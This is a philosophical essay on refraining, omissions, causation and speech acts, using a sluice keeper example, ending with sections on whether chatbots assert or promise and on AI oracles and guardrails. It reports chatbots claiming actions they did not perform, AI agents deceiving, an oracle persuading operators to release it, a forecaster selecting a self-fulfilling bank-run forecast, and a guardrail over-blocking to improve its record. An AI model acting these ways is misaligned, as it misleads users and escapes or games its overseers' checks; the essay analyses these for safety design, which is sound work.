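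Payton's view also requires a broad idea of what an event is. Many philosophers think of events as changes, but nothing need change when someone refrains from eating a second chocolate and goes on watching television. If we widen the idea to include staying the same, as Smith does with bodily movement, there will always be an event when someone refrains.

But ensuring isn't enough to determine who refrained. Sitting in the hut with his newspaper keeps the forgetful keeper from the wheel just as effectively as sitting there with his lunch keeps the other man from it. If only one of them refrained, the difference must lie in what they intended. So even if we accept Payton's events, we still need to understand the intention.

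### Clarke: agency without an action

Clarke's own view is that a person who refrains is exercising agency, but often isn't performing any action by refraining. He offers five conditions that are together enough for a person to refrain from something at a given time:

- She has the ability and the opportunity to do it then.
- She believes that she can do it.
- Shortly before and at that time, she intends not to do it.
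- Her intention prevents her from doing it, without taking away her control over whether she does.
- She is aware that she is not doing it.

None of the conditions mentions an action, or anything else that could be "the refraining". The intention prevents the action by diverting a process that would have led to it, such as the keeper's deliberation about whether to get up. Normally he can still change his mind, though he would have lost control of the matter if the intention had made him faint.

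A keeper who was about to get up, thought of the flood and sat down again meets all five conditions. By three o'clock, though, he may no longer feel tempted or troubled by the gate, and then there is no process left to divert. Clarke says that in cases like this an intention often has a subtler effect, such as turning the agent's attention to other things. Sometimes it needn't have even that effect. Someone who has refrained from smoking for twenty years and is never tempted now deserves credit for the nights as well as the days. Gilbert Ryle held that so-called negative actions are really "lines of action", a category that also includes general policies such as taking only cold baths.

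Clarke doesn't claim that his conditions are necessary, and some of his other examples fail to meet them. In one, a walker at a fork in a path chooses the shorter way on the left and realises that she is giving up the view on the right. She intentionally doesn't take the right-hand path, but she may never have formed an intention *not* to take it. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2014 book, *Omissions*, Clarke requires some intention with relevant content, but not an intention not to act or a decision. Wanting not to do something and noticing that one isn't doing it is not enough.

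People often refrain from doing something without deciding not to do it. Clarke, in *Freedom, Responsibility, and Omitting to Act*, describes seeing a "Fresh Paint" sign and not touching the object. He never wondered whether to touch it, so he had nothing to decide. Still, he was able to touch it, it was up to him whether he did, and he might deserve some credit for not spoiling the paint. Clarke concludes that people can be directly responsible for something that is neither an action nor the result of one.

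Payton objects to this middle position in another chapter, *Mere Manifestations of Agency?*, arguing that actions are harder to separate from things that merely manifest agency than they appear. But Clarke can separate them, because someone who acts intentionally carries out an intention to do something, whereas the man who leaves the paint alone need not carry out any such intention. This distinction works for the paint case, though there will be unclear cases between the man who simply walks past the paint and the mime who strains to keep still.

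Even so, Maria Alvarez offers a reason to group the two sides together. In her view, the power to act is a *two-way* power, either to do a thing or not to do it. A man who decides not to drive his car uses the same power as a man who drives. This fits the keeper well, since he had the choice and made it, whether or not we call the result an action.

Clarke's account is untidy because it combines a causal theory of actions with separate sets of conditions for the various ways of not acting. He accepts this because he thinks the subject itself is varied. The untidiness seems worth accepting, since attempts to treat every case alike either leave out the relaxed keeper, as Brand's does, or count the position of the keeper's body as his deed.

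### Did he intend to omit, or omit to intend?

Causal theorists who give up the claim that refraining is an action may still want to explain what makes it intentional. They would naturally say that the keeper's intention to leave the gate open causes him not to close it, but Carolina Sartorio argued in 2009 that something else causes it.

Suppose a man on the bank of a pond sees a child drowning and strolls away. The child dies because he didn't jump in, not because he strolled, since she would also have died if he had sat down. Sartorio thinks the same holds for what goes on in his mind. He didn't jump in because he didn't form an intention to jump in. The intention he did form, not to jump in, is like the stroll. *Reconciling omissions and causalism* (Bacchini 2018) presents Sartorio's argument as a comparison of two possible causes of his omission, of which the missing intention is the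 better candidate. If that is right, a theory that explains intentional behaviour by the mental states that cause it is incomplete.

This is partly right. If the keeper had formed no intention about the gate, it would have stayed open anyway, so his intention to leave it open can seem to make no difference. But in some cases it does. If he was already on his way to the wheel when he decided to let the field flood, he would otherwise have closed the gate.

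Clarke replies more generally that a missing intention can't by itself make an omission intentional, because the forgetful keeper has no intention to close the gate either. On Sartorio's stricter proposal, an omission is intentional if it results from the person's *intentionally* omitting to form the intention, which she says happens when someone voluntarily fails to form it after weighing the reasons for and against. Clarke objects that "voluntarily" assumes what it was supposed to explain. Weighing the reasons isn't enough either, because a person may deliberate for an hour and fail to make up his mind. Explaining the omission to form the intention by a further intentional omission would start an endless series.

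He adds that people can refrain without deliberating. When a walker sees a snake on the path ahead, she immediately intends not to take another step, and stops. She hasn't considered whether to form an intention to walk on.

Clarke doubts that the keeper's intention causes an absence, so he still has to explain what it does. He argues that it must cause some of what the person goes on to think and do. When Ann decides not to collect Bob from the airport, for example, she wonders what to do instead, decides to play the piano, and plays it. To show that this effect is necessary, Clarke imagines Diana, who decides not to save a drowning child and then walks over to get a better view. Unknown to her, a chip in her brain produces all her thoughts and movements after she decides, and her decision affects none of them. Clarke judges that she doesn't intentionally omit to jump in.

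Not everyone will share that judgement, because Diana decided to let the child drown, and the child drowned while she watched, as she had intended. Sartorio accepts the judgement but explains it differently, and Clarke admits that a single example may not settle the matter.

Bacchini tries to remove the competition altogether. He holds that an omission always takes some specific form, just as a red thing is always some specific shade of red. Someone who omits to go to New York on Monday does so by watching television in San Francisco, or by going to Rome. According to Bacchini, the keeper's intending to leave the gate open is the specific form that his not intending to close it takes, so the two don't compete, any more than a thing's being scarlet competes with its being red.

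Sartorio and Clarke may also be explaining different things. The absence of an intention to close the gate explains well why it stayed open, whether the keeper wanted the flood or simply forgot. But only the keeper who wanted the flood left it open on purpose, and the explanation for that must be something the forgetful keeper lacks.

### Countless omissions, and forgotten ones

While the keeper eats his lunch, he is also not tiling a floor and not flying to New Delhi. Bacchini accepts that these are omissions too, all realised by his eating lunch. He thinks we mention only the few that matter because they surprise us, upset somebody's plans or break a rule. Clarke instead holds that, apart from intentional cases, not doing something normally counts as an omission only if the person had meant to do it or some norm or ideal called for it. On either view, the keeper's failure to fly to New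 Delhi is not an exercise of his agency, because flying there never crossed his mind.

Forgetting to close the gate, by contrast, does matter. Clarke calls it an *unwitting omission*. He suggests that a person unwittingly omits to do something if she ought to do it at a certain time, is able to do it and has the opportunity, believes that she can, doesn't do it, and isn't aware of not doing it. The forgetful keeper fits this description, provided that he would have said he could close the gate if asked.

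It is implausible to call the keeper's forgetting an action. He may have dozed off over his newspaper by the time he should have been at the wheel, and anyone who counts his forgetting as an action would then have to say that he was acting while asleep. This is a reason to doubt Mises's remark that negligence is action. The keeper can still be to blame, because blame doesn't always require an action.

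### What one could not have done

The philosophers Joel Feinberg, Bach and Clarke hold that a person omits to do something only if he is able to do it. Otherwise, as Bacchini notes, a man who goes jogging would be omitting to fly to the constellation Lyra. Von Wright set the same condition for forbearing.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza test the connection between ability and blame with an example known as Sharks. John is walking on a beach when he sees a child drowning. He believes he could easily swim out and save her, but he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached her. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, since he couldn't have saved her, though he may well be responsible for not trying.

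That answer also fits the keeper whose gate has jammed. He could refrain from trying the wheel but not from closing the gate, since it would not have closed. His attitude is as bad as that of a keeper who lets the water through a working gate, but only the second keeper could have prevented the flood.

Locke's man in the locked room doesn't refute this, since we can agree with Locke that he stays voluntarily and still deny that he refrains from leaving. At most, he refrains from trying the door.

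An agent can meet the ability requirement if he was able to act when he decided not to, even if he no longer can when the time comes. Clarke mentions somebody who intentionally misses a conference after making no arrangements to go, and who need not be aware on the day that he is missing it. By then it may also be too late for him to get there, but he could have attended when he chose not to make arrangements. Likewise, a keeper who goes to sea for the day to let the field flood can't close the gate at three o'clock, but he could have closed it at nine, and that is enough for us to say he left it open on purpose.

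### Whether an omission can be a cause

Suppose a keeper leaves a gate open and the river floods a field, though he never touches the water. If leaving the gate open is nothing at all, it is hard to see how it could have caused the flood, since causes seem to be things with the power to bring other things about.

On the other hand, absences behave like causes in many ways. The open gate made a flood more likely, and we could have predicted the flood from the keeper's inaction. The flood would not have happened without that inaction, and a man who wanted a flood could use the inaction as a means. Clarke lists these points in favour of causation by absences, then gives the main difficulty: far too many absences would count as causes. He forgot to buy milk on the way home, and would have bought it if any of his readers had reminded him. Yet no one would say that each reader caused him to come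 home without milk. By the same reasoning, every passer-by who could have turned the wheel would be a cause of the flood.

The philosopher C. B. Martin distinguishes causally *operative* factors, which produce an effect, from factors that are only causally *relevant*. Exposure to the sun burns a swimmer's skin, and the lack of sunscreen is relevant because sunscreen would have prevented the burn. In the sluice case, the river is operative and the keeper's inaction is relevant, because turning the wheel would have shut the gate and kept the water out. So we can say that the field flooded *as a result of* his not closing the gate, without claiming that an absence produced the flood. We can't say this if the gate was jammed, because nothing he did to the wheel would have stopped the flood.

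Clarke suspects that once we agree on all this, the remaining dispute is mostly about how to use the word "cause". But we still have to explain how the keeper differs from the passers-by, whose inaction was as relevant as his. We blame the flood on him because closing the gate was his job. Sarah McGrath and Judith Jarvis Thomson propose that such norms help determine which omissions are really causes.

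Clarke doubts this, and there is good reason to. Suppose two men are sitting on the bank, equally able to reach the wheel, and at noon the keeper's duty passes from one to the other. If norms determine causes, the change of shift alters what caused the flood, although it alters nothing about the river, the gate or what either man does. It is more natural to say that both men's inaction is causally relevant, and that the duty explains why we single out one of them when we ask who is to blame. Duty isn't the only reason we single someone out. If the man off duty saw the water coming, hated the farmer and stayed where he was, we would mention him too.

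### Action, cause and blame

Three questions about the keeper are easy to confuse: whether he acted, whether the flood resulted from what he did or didn't do, and whether leaving the gate open was as bad as opening a closed one would have been. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

The policeman who clamps his arm to his side acts, but he lets the suspect escape rather than freeing him. The forgetful keeper does not act when he leaves the gate open, but the flood still results from his forgetting. A keeper who sits on his hands to stop himself from closing the gate does act, but if the gate has in fact jammed, his action makes no difference to the field.

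So moral philosophers need a separate way to distinguish making something happen from allowing it. Jonathan Bennett uses two short stories. In *Push*, a vehicle stands on a slope above a cliff, and somebody pushes it over. In *Stayback*, the vehicle is already rolling, and somebody who could block it with a rock doesn't. Bennett considers all the ways each person could have moved. Very few of them would have sent the standing vehicle over the cliff, so the pusher makes it fall. Almost all of them would have left the rolling vehicle to fall, so the other person allows it. By this test the keeper allows the flood, because nearly any way he could have moved would have left the gate open.

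Whether the person keeps still is irrelevant to the test. Only a few of the ways the mime could move her body would count as holding the pose. If a burglar alarm went off because she stayed motionless in front of a sensor, she would have set it off, not merely allowed it to ring.

The test also doesn't show whether making something happen is worse than allowing it. Bennett thought the difference between the two has no moral weight of its own. Walton disagrees in *Omissions and Other Negative Actions*, holding that a passive course is sometimes less culpable simply because it is passive. Sandis (2021), in *What is it to do nothing?*, thinks we should reject any moral theory that assumes actions divide neatly into positive and negative ones.

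The sluice example gives some support to both sides. A keeper who opens a closed gate to ruin the farmer seems no worse than one who leaves an open gate alone for the same reason, when he could have closed it in two minutes. But suppose the second keeper could reach the wheel only by wading through a current that might drown him. We would not condemn him for staying on the bank, though we would condemn him for opening the gate, even if keeping it closed had been just as dangerous. Anyone who thinks this difference is moral has to defend it with a moral argument, perhaps about how much we may demand of one person for the sake of another's field. It would not be enough to prove that the keeper on the bank did not act, since the keeper who could have closed the gate in two minutes may not have acted either.

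## When speaking or staying silent is an action

If the keeper says at breakfast that he will close the gate at noon, he has not closed it yet and may never do so. In the chapter that Mises Daily excerpts, Mises warns readers not to confuse announcing an act with performing it, because a man's total behaviour counts, not his talk about plans he never carries out. Mises did think that talking can be an action, however. If the keeper announces his plan so that his wife will stop worrying about the river, the announcement is an action with its own end. A keeper with an assistant at the wheel can also get the gate closed just by giving an order.

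Mises's warning is sensible for plans, but not for everything people say about their own acts. If the keeper tells his employer "I resign," he is talking about resigning, and he resigns by saying it.

### Doing things with words

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin built a theory on such cases in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He called utterances like "I resign", "I bet you sixpence" and "I name this ship" *performatives*, because someone who says them in the right circumstances performs the act rather than merely describing it.

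It would be odd to reply "That's false" to a resignation, but a performative can go wrong in other ways. Philosophers call the requirements for a performative *felicity conditions*. On Austin's account, there must be an accepted procedure, and the right people must follow it correctly and completely in the right circumstances. Otherwise the act does not take place. A passer-by cannot resign from the keeper's job, whatever he says. Participants should also have the intentions that the procedure calls for, but insincerity does not usually cancel the act. A keeper who promises to close the gate without intending to has still promised.

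Austin came to doubt that performatives were a separate class. The keeper can warn the farmer by saying either "I warn you that the river is rising," which looks like a performative, or "The river is rising," which looks like a plain statement. Austin therefore turned to a distinction that applies to almost anything people say. Suppose the keeper telephones the farmer and says, "The river will be in your bottom field by one."

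- His *locutionary act* is saying those words with their ordinary meaning.
- His *illocutionary act* is what he does *in* saying them, which is to warn the farmer.
- His *perlocutionary act* is what he brings about *by* saying them, such as alarming the farmer or getting him to move his sheep.

An actor who speaks the same line on stage performs the locutionary act but warns nobody. Green explains in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that a speaker performs an illocutionary act by committing himself to what he says, and that an actor makes no such commitment.

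The warning can also fail at the farmer's end. Austin held that a person has not warned someone unless the listener hears the words and takes them as a warning. If the line is dead, the keeper has only tried to warn the farmer. But once the farmer understands the warning, the keeper has warned him, even if he goes back to bed and the sheep drown. So the warning is a complete action as well as a means to saving the sheep.

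This is a problem for the logic of "seeing to it that". The farmer may not pick up the telephone, so nothing the keeper chooses to do guarantees that he warns the farmer. At most, the keeper sees to it that he dials and speaks. Yet people warn each other every day, which is another reason to think the guarantee condition is too strict to cover everything we call doing something.

### Promising and predicting

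"I will close the gate at noon" can be a prediction, a statement of intention or a promise. Since the words are the same, the difference must lie in the illocutionary act.

A keeper who predicts that he will close the gate relies on evidence, such as what he did last week, much as he would in predicting the river. If the gate stays open, he was mistaken. If he had promised the farmer that he would close it, the farmer could also complain of being let down. A statement of intention is different from both. A keeper who tells his wife that he means to close the gate isn't guessing from evidence, but he can change his mind without wronging her.

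Computer scientists have defined what a promise creates, because programs that deal with each other need a record of who owes what. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from this work in which a *commitment* has six parts. A debtor owes a creditor some action, once a certain condition holds, within a certain time, unless something releases the debtor. For example, the keeper may owe it to the farmer to close the gate once the river passes the second mark and before it reaches the field, unless the farmer releases him. A prediction has no debtor or creditor, and the farmer cannot release the keeper from one.

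A keeper with a bad memory has good evidence for the prediction "I'll probably forget the gate." That evidence doesn't excuse him from a promise, but it does give him a reason to set an alarm.

A promise also presupposes that the speaker can keep it, whereas people can predict things they can't control. If the keeper doesn't know that the gate has jammed, he can sincerely promise to close it, and the farmer will then rely on something that cannot happen.

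### What silence can do

Mises wrote that "to talk or not to talk" may be action. If a keeper knows that he could ring the farmer and chooses not to, he refrains from warning the farmer, whether or not his silence means anything. Sometimes people also tell each other things by staying silent.

Suppose the keeper and the farmer have agreed that the keeper will ring before noon if the river is going to reach the field. Noon passes without a call, and the farmer leaves his sheep where they are.

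| Why the telephone didn't ring | What the keeper did |
|---|---|
| The river is low, and he is keeping to the arrangement | He told the farmer that the field was safe |
| The river is high, and he wants the sheep to drown | He told the farmer, falsely, that the field was safe |
| He is asleep | He told the farmer nothing, though the farmer drew a conclusion |
| He dialled, but the line was down | He tried to warn the farmer |

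If there had been no arrangement, the keeper would have told the farmer nothing by staying silent, even if he wanted the sheep to drown. He would only have withheld a warning. That may be just as wicked, but the farmer could not later accuse the keeper of letting him think it was safe.

For a silence to communicate, then, both people must expect that one of them would speak if things were otherwise, and each must be able to rely on the other knowing this. The silent person must also intend the other to draw the conclusion, partly because he recognises that he is meant to. This second requirement adapts the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of what it is for a speaker to mean something. The sleeping keeper meets the first requirement but has no such intention.

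A question can create the expectation without any arrangement. If the farmer asks the keeper whether he will close the gate, and the keeper looks at him and goes on eating, the keeper has refused. If he had not heard the question, his silence would have been only the absence of an answer. Silence has no words, so its meaning has to come from the question. It can answer "Will you close it?" but not "How high will the river get?"

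Silence can give consent in the same way. When a chairman says that the minutes will stand unless somebody objects, the members who keep quiet approve them. A member who has fallen asleep hasn't approved or communicated anything, but the rule gives his silence the same effect, and the minutes stand.

One person cannot decide alone that another's silence will count as agreement. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), an uncle offered his nephew £30 15s for a horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard no more about it. The nephew meant to sell it to him but did not reply. The court held that there was no contract, because the nephew had never communicated his acceptance to his uncle and the uncle had no right to treat silence as acceptance.

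Austin allowed that people can perform illocutionary acts without words, for instance by throwing a tomato in protest. The keeper who tells the farmer that the field is safe by not ringing him does so without even a gesture. This is awkward for Clarke's view that refraining often involves no action, since telling somebody something seems to be a clear case of action. Clarke could reply that the farmer learns something from the keeper's exercise of agency, even though no event of telling occurs. But then whether telling somebody something is an action depends on whether it takes a telephone call, which is odd, since the farmer learns the same thing from the same person either way.

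### Text that a language model produces

A language model is a program that has learned from a lot of text how text is likely to continue. Companies build chatbots by training these models further. If a chatbot on the farmer's phone produces the sentence "The river will be in your bottom field by one", it is not obvious that anyone has warned him.

Green begins with what Austin called a *phatic act*, which is simpler than a warning. A person performs one by uttering words as words of a certain language, in keeping with its grammar. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb, but not knowing that it means the dog barks. His words are still Swahili, and they are true if the dog is barking. Dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would not be words, because grammar did not influence where it fell. Grammar does influence what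 language models produce, so Green concludes that their output consists of real words with their usual meanings. He takes no position on whether models also perform illocutionary acts.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) likewise holds that the sentences are meaningful by ordinary conventions, and that this implies nothing about intentions or mental states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They hold that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Green's Swahili example makes this hard to accept without qualification, since he doesn't know what he is saying. But he presumably intends to speak Swahili, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this kind of intention is enough. In any case, a meaningful sentence is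 not enough for the farmer to have received a warning.

Some philosophers argue that no chatbot can warn anybody, because speaking is a kind of action, action requires intentions, and language models have none. Their test is whether we can ask if the speaker made a mistake or lied. We can ask this about a human forecaster whose warning gives a farmer the wrong time, but they say we can only ask whether a chatbot malfunctioned.

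The test is a good one, but some AI systems may now pass it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) refers to experiments in which AI agents engaged in deception or pursued goals that their operators had not specified. If a system gives a false answer because that answer serves a goal, we can reasonably distinguish this from a breakdown. The sceptics can reply that such goals come from the system's training and are not its own, whereas even a bacterium has the goal of keeping itself alive. But their argument then depends on what makes a goal one's own, and not just on the fact that speaking is acting.

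Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), avoids this dispute. He leaves open whether language models have intentions and argues that they cannot have intentions about other minds. On an analysis he adapts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, a speaker asserts that it is raining if:

- he utters a sentence that means that it is raining;
- he intends to cause a hearer to believe it;
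- he intends the hearer to come to believe it by recognising this intention.

A speaker therefore needs some grasp of what beliefs and intentions are. Tiehen thinks this means understanding what they cause, and he agrees with the computer scientist Judea Pearl that a system cannot learn causes from statistical patterns alone. He illustrates this with church records from Murcia, Spain, where the chance of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records think drought led to both the prayers and, later, the rain. But the correlation alone fits equally well with the hypothesis that the prayers worked. Tiehen concludes that a chatbot that produced "Please God, make it rain" would not be praying.

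The most obvious objection is that language models do well on tests of reasoning about other minds. On questions with six layers of mental states (such as "I know that you believe that I want..."), people answered 82% correctly and GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered 93% correctly. Tiehen replies that the models may have learned how words like "belief" go together without understanding the states those words stand for.

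That is possible, but his argument that it *must* be so is weak. Much of the text a model learns from states what causes what, not just what is correlated, and this includes the economists' explanation of the rain in Murcia. Developers also train chatbots on people's reactions to the chatbots' output, which is closer to an experiment than to passive observation. Tiehen also acknowledges that his conclusion may not follow on other theories of speech acts. On one of these, an assertion expresses the speaker's belief, and the speaker need not intend anything about the hearer's mind.

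In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set requirements that are easier to check. To assert things, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are. The agents who deal with it must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only learned to continue text does not meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may change that, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that such a model still cannot be sanctioned, and so does not assert.

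Giving a chatbot's bad answer a low rating, which developers later use to retrain the model, is more like recalibrating a barometer than reproaching a person, though a critic might call it a sanction. If the keeper gives a false alarm, the farmer's anger leaves him worse off and gives him a reason to be more careful before he rings again, but it is doubtful that the farmer's anger would leave the chatbot worse off.

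Schlangen (2025) argues that assertion requires personhood, which language models lack, so chatbots produce only "loose talk". He also sets out the reverse argument, that models assert and are therefore persons. Both arguments assume that assertion requires personhood, so anyone who finds both conclusions implausible has reason to suspect that this assumption is false. *The Polite Liar* (2025) assumes that models assert. If a model with no access to a calendar produces "The meeting is at 3 PM", the paper counts this as an assertion that lacks the justification a speaker ought to have.

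Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, look to how assertion develops for a middle position, and classify what chatbots do as *proto-assertion*. They reject the suggestions that chatbots assert only on somebody else's behalf and that we merely pretend they assert. Proto-assertion seems the most natural description of what happens when a chatbot tells the farmer about the river. He can treat the sentence as information, check it and correct it, but he can't hold the chatbot to it.

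### Who has promised?

Whether anyone can hold the speaker to its words matters more when the words are a promise. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether someone who receives an email containing a promise, an order or a job offer has really received one, now that a language model may have written the email. If the keeper asks a chatbot to draft an email promising to close the gate, reads it and sends it, he has almost certainly made a promise, because he used the chatbot much as he might use a secretary.

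The difficult case is a chatbot that answers the farmer without anybody reading the answer first. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we can't generally say the company running the chatbot has promised through it, as a firm may promise through an employee, because speech acts always create commitments and the chatbot itself seems the best candidate for bearing them. If so, either chatbots do not really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. But a company can accept responsibility in advance for what its chatbot tells customers, and a law can impose it. The farmer would then have somebody to complain to, whether or not the chatbot had really spoken.

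Tang and colleagues ask whether chatbots' promises could come true, setting aside the question of what chatbots mean. A chatbot that produces "I will remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes to it. Tang and colleagues call a promise an *empty commitment* when nothing in the chatbot's tools or set-up can carry it out. Like the promise to close a jammed gate, such a promise is certain to fail from the start.

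Tang and colleagues tested four freely available models with 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, 45.9% of their responses either made an empty promise or claimed to have done something they had not done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more advanced model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of its responses, mainly because it declined or asked questions. Empty promises are probably much rarer in ordinary use, because the requests were designed to invite promises. The researchers wrote 153 of them from templates, and no request from two large collections of real chatbot conversations passed their review.

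In some tests, the models had a tool for scheduling reminders, but every model sometimes promised a reminder without using it. Mises distinguished announcing an act from performing it, and here an engineer can check the difference by looking for the tool call. Telling the smaller models the facts about their set-up cut their failures nearly in half when no tool could do the job, but made no difference when a scheduler was available. Their failures with the scheduler do not seem to have come from a lack of information about what they could do.

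### Machines that only answer questions

If words can be actions, limiting a machine to speech is not enough to make it harmless. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) discuss such machines, which they call *oracles*. An oracle has no robot arms or network connection and only answers questions. They point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. A sufficiently capable oracle might persuade its operators to release it.

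An answer can also have effects without persuading anyone of anything false. Suppose a financial authority publishes *p*, its forecast probability that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. If *p* is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the true probability of a run is 0.2. If *p* is 0.5 or more, many depositors panic and the true probability is 0.95.

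The authority uses a system that picks *p* to minimise its expected squared error. Count a run as 1 and no run as 0, and let *q* be the true probability of a run. The expected squared error is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is even to someone who knows that probability.

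| Forecast *p* | True probability *q* | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

The forecasts 0.2 and 0.95 are both *self-consistent*, since publishing either makes it correct, and neither is a lie. The system publishes 0.95 because it has the smaller error, and the bank probably collapses.

Squared error normally rewards honest forecasting. It is a *proper scoring rule*, so a forecaster does best by reporting what he really expects. But that result assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, the second term, *q*(1 − *q*), starts to matter. This term is small whenever the outcome is nearly certain, so the system favours whichever forecast makes what happens to the bank more predictable. If calm depositors had left only a 0.02 chance of a run, the calm forecast would have had an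 error of 0.0196 and the system would have chosen it.

### Is the forecast a means to an end?

That depends on how the system arrives at its forecast. The system just described works out what would follow from each possible forecast and publishes the one with the smallest error. Publishing 0.95 is a means to the run, and the run is a means to a small error, just as Anscombe's man at the pump moves his arms to work the pump and works the pump to poison the people in the house. The forecast is therefore plainly more than a report, although the system presumably feels no uneasiness and so does not meet all of Mises's conditions. Whether the system counts as an agent depends partly on formal tests of agency.

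A simpler system might only adjust its forecast to match how often runs have happened after its earlier forecasts. If it starts at 0.6, runs follow 95% of the time, so it moves up to 0.95 and stays there. If it starts at 0.4, it moves down to 0.2 and stays there, although 0.95 would have given it a smaller error. So this system may cause a run, but it does not do so *in order to* be accurate. The distinction makes no difference to depositors who lose their savings, but it matters to a designer because the simpler system's behaviour depends on where it starts, whereas the first system would end up causing a run from any starting point.

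### Answers that do not aim at their own effects

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* is designed to remove the incentive. On a few randomly chosen occasions, which they call *erasures*, nobody ever sees the oracle's answer. An automatic process waits to see what happens and then rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

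*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* scores the answer *o* against the true outcome *F*. An answer can affect the world only if people read it, and in those cases the oracle gains nothing from the effect.

Suppose an erasure happens on one day in 100, and a run has probability 0.2 if the authority publishes no forecast. The oracle's expected reward for a forecast *p* is then −0.01 × [(*p* − 0.2)² + 0.16], which is highest when *p* = 0.2. On the other 99 days the authority publishes 0.2, depositors stay calm, and the forecast is correct.

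The example assumes that a missing forecast has no effect of its own. But if the authority normally publishes a forecast every Monday, depositors may take a blank Monday as a sign that it is hiding something. The silence would then be a message, or look like one, and might start the run by itself. To prevent this, the authority has to explain beforehand that it omits forecasts at random, so that depositors can infer nothing about the bank from a blank Monday.

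The counterfactual oracle also predicts what would happen if its answer stayed hidden, which is slightly different from what people may think they are asking. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When they published a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict profits without the effect of publication.

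This is the right question for a warning. The farmer wants to know whether his sheep will drown if nobody moves them, so that he can move them and make the forecast false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about asking an oracle to identify future risks, where we want to use the predictions to keep them from coming true. It also proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to withhold a real forecast, though the answers depend on how good that model is.

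Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, is limited to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but it doesn't solve the bank's problem. Suppose the list contains "run", "no run" and a blank, and the oracle scores a point for a correct prediction. If it stays silent, there is a 0.8 chance of no run, so "no run" is the best description of that future. But if it says "run", depositors panic and the prediction has a 0.95 chance of being right. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking such an oracle any question where giving an unlikely answer can make that answer likely.

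Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and propose a "non-agentic" system called *Scientist AI*, which would help researchers and could also act as a guardrail on AI agents that other people build. They see the main danger in systems that plan and pursue goals. The bank example partly supports them, because the forecaster that compares the effects of its answers is more dangerous than the one that only fits its forecasts to the past. But both forecasters produce only numbers, so restricting a system to answers is not enough to make it non-agentic. Its designers also have to make sure that it doesn't select answers for their effects.

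A guardrail's answers are designed to have immediate effects. Suppose a guardrail estimates how likely an agent's next step is to cause harm, and the operators block any step with an estimate above 1%. An estimate of 2% then blocks the step as well as describing its risk, because an accepted procedure gives it that force, much as one does for "I resign". If the operators judge the guardrail only on the steps that went ahead, it can also improve its record by blocking every step it is unsure about.

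If a step goes ahead unless the guardrail objects, a crashed guardrail lets everything through, and the operators may take its silence for approval, just as the farmer takes the sleeping keeper's silence to mean that his field is safe. The operators can avoid this by requiring explicit approval for each step, so that a step doesn't go ahead if the guardrail fails to respond.

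## What makes an AI system an agent in formal models

In the bank example, one forecaster compares the consequences of each number it could publish, while the other only adjusts its forecasts to match past runs. It is natural to call the first an agent, but less clear whether the second is one. Several formal definitions would settle such cases, and they differ mainly in what they require of an agent beyond producing outputs.

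*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes the least demanding definition, which comes from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Under this definition, an agent is anything we can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. If the river authority replaces the sluice keeper with a float that switches on a motor and closes the gate when the water rises, the float and motor together are an agent.

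Engineers find this definition useful because they need a word for whatever connects a program's inputs to its outputs. But it doesn't mention means or ends, so it doesn't distinguish acting from merely responding, and it leaves "acting" undefined. Barandiaran and colleagues, who find a minimal kind of agency in bacteria, complained in 2009 that many definitions in AI rely on undefined terms in this way.

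### The intentional stance and minimal agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished agents from other systems by how we explain their behavior. We can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would be rational for it to do. He called the third approach the *intentional stance*, and thought we are justified in treating a system as an agent when this helps us predict it. Supposing that the float wants a dry field doesn't improve our predictions, because we already know that the gate closes when the float rises. But if we know that a keeper wants a flood, we can predict that he will leave the gate open, hide the key and ignore the telephone.

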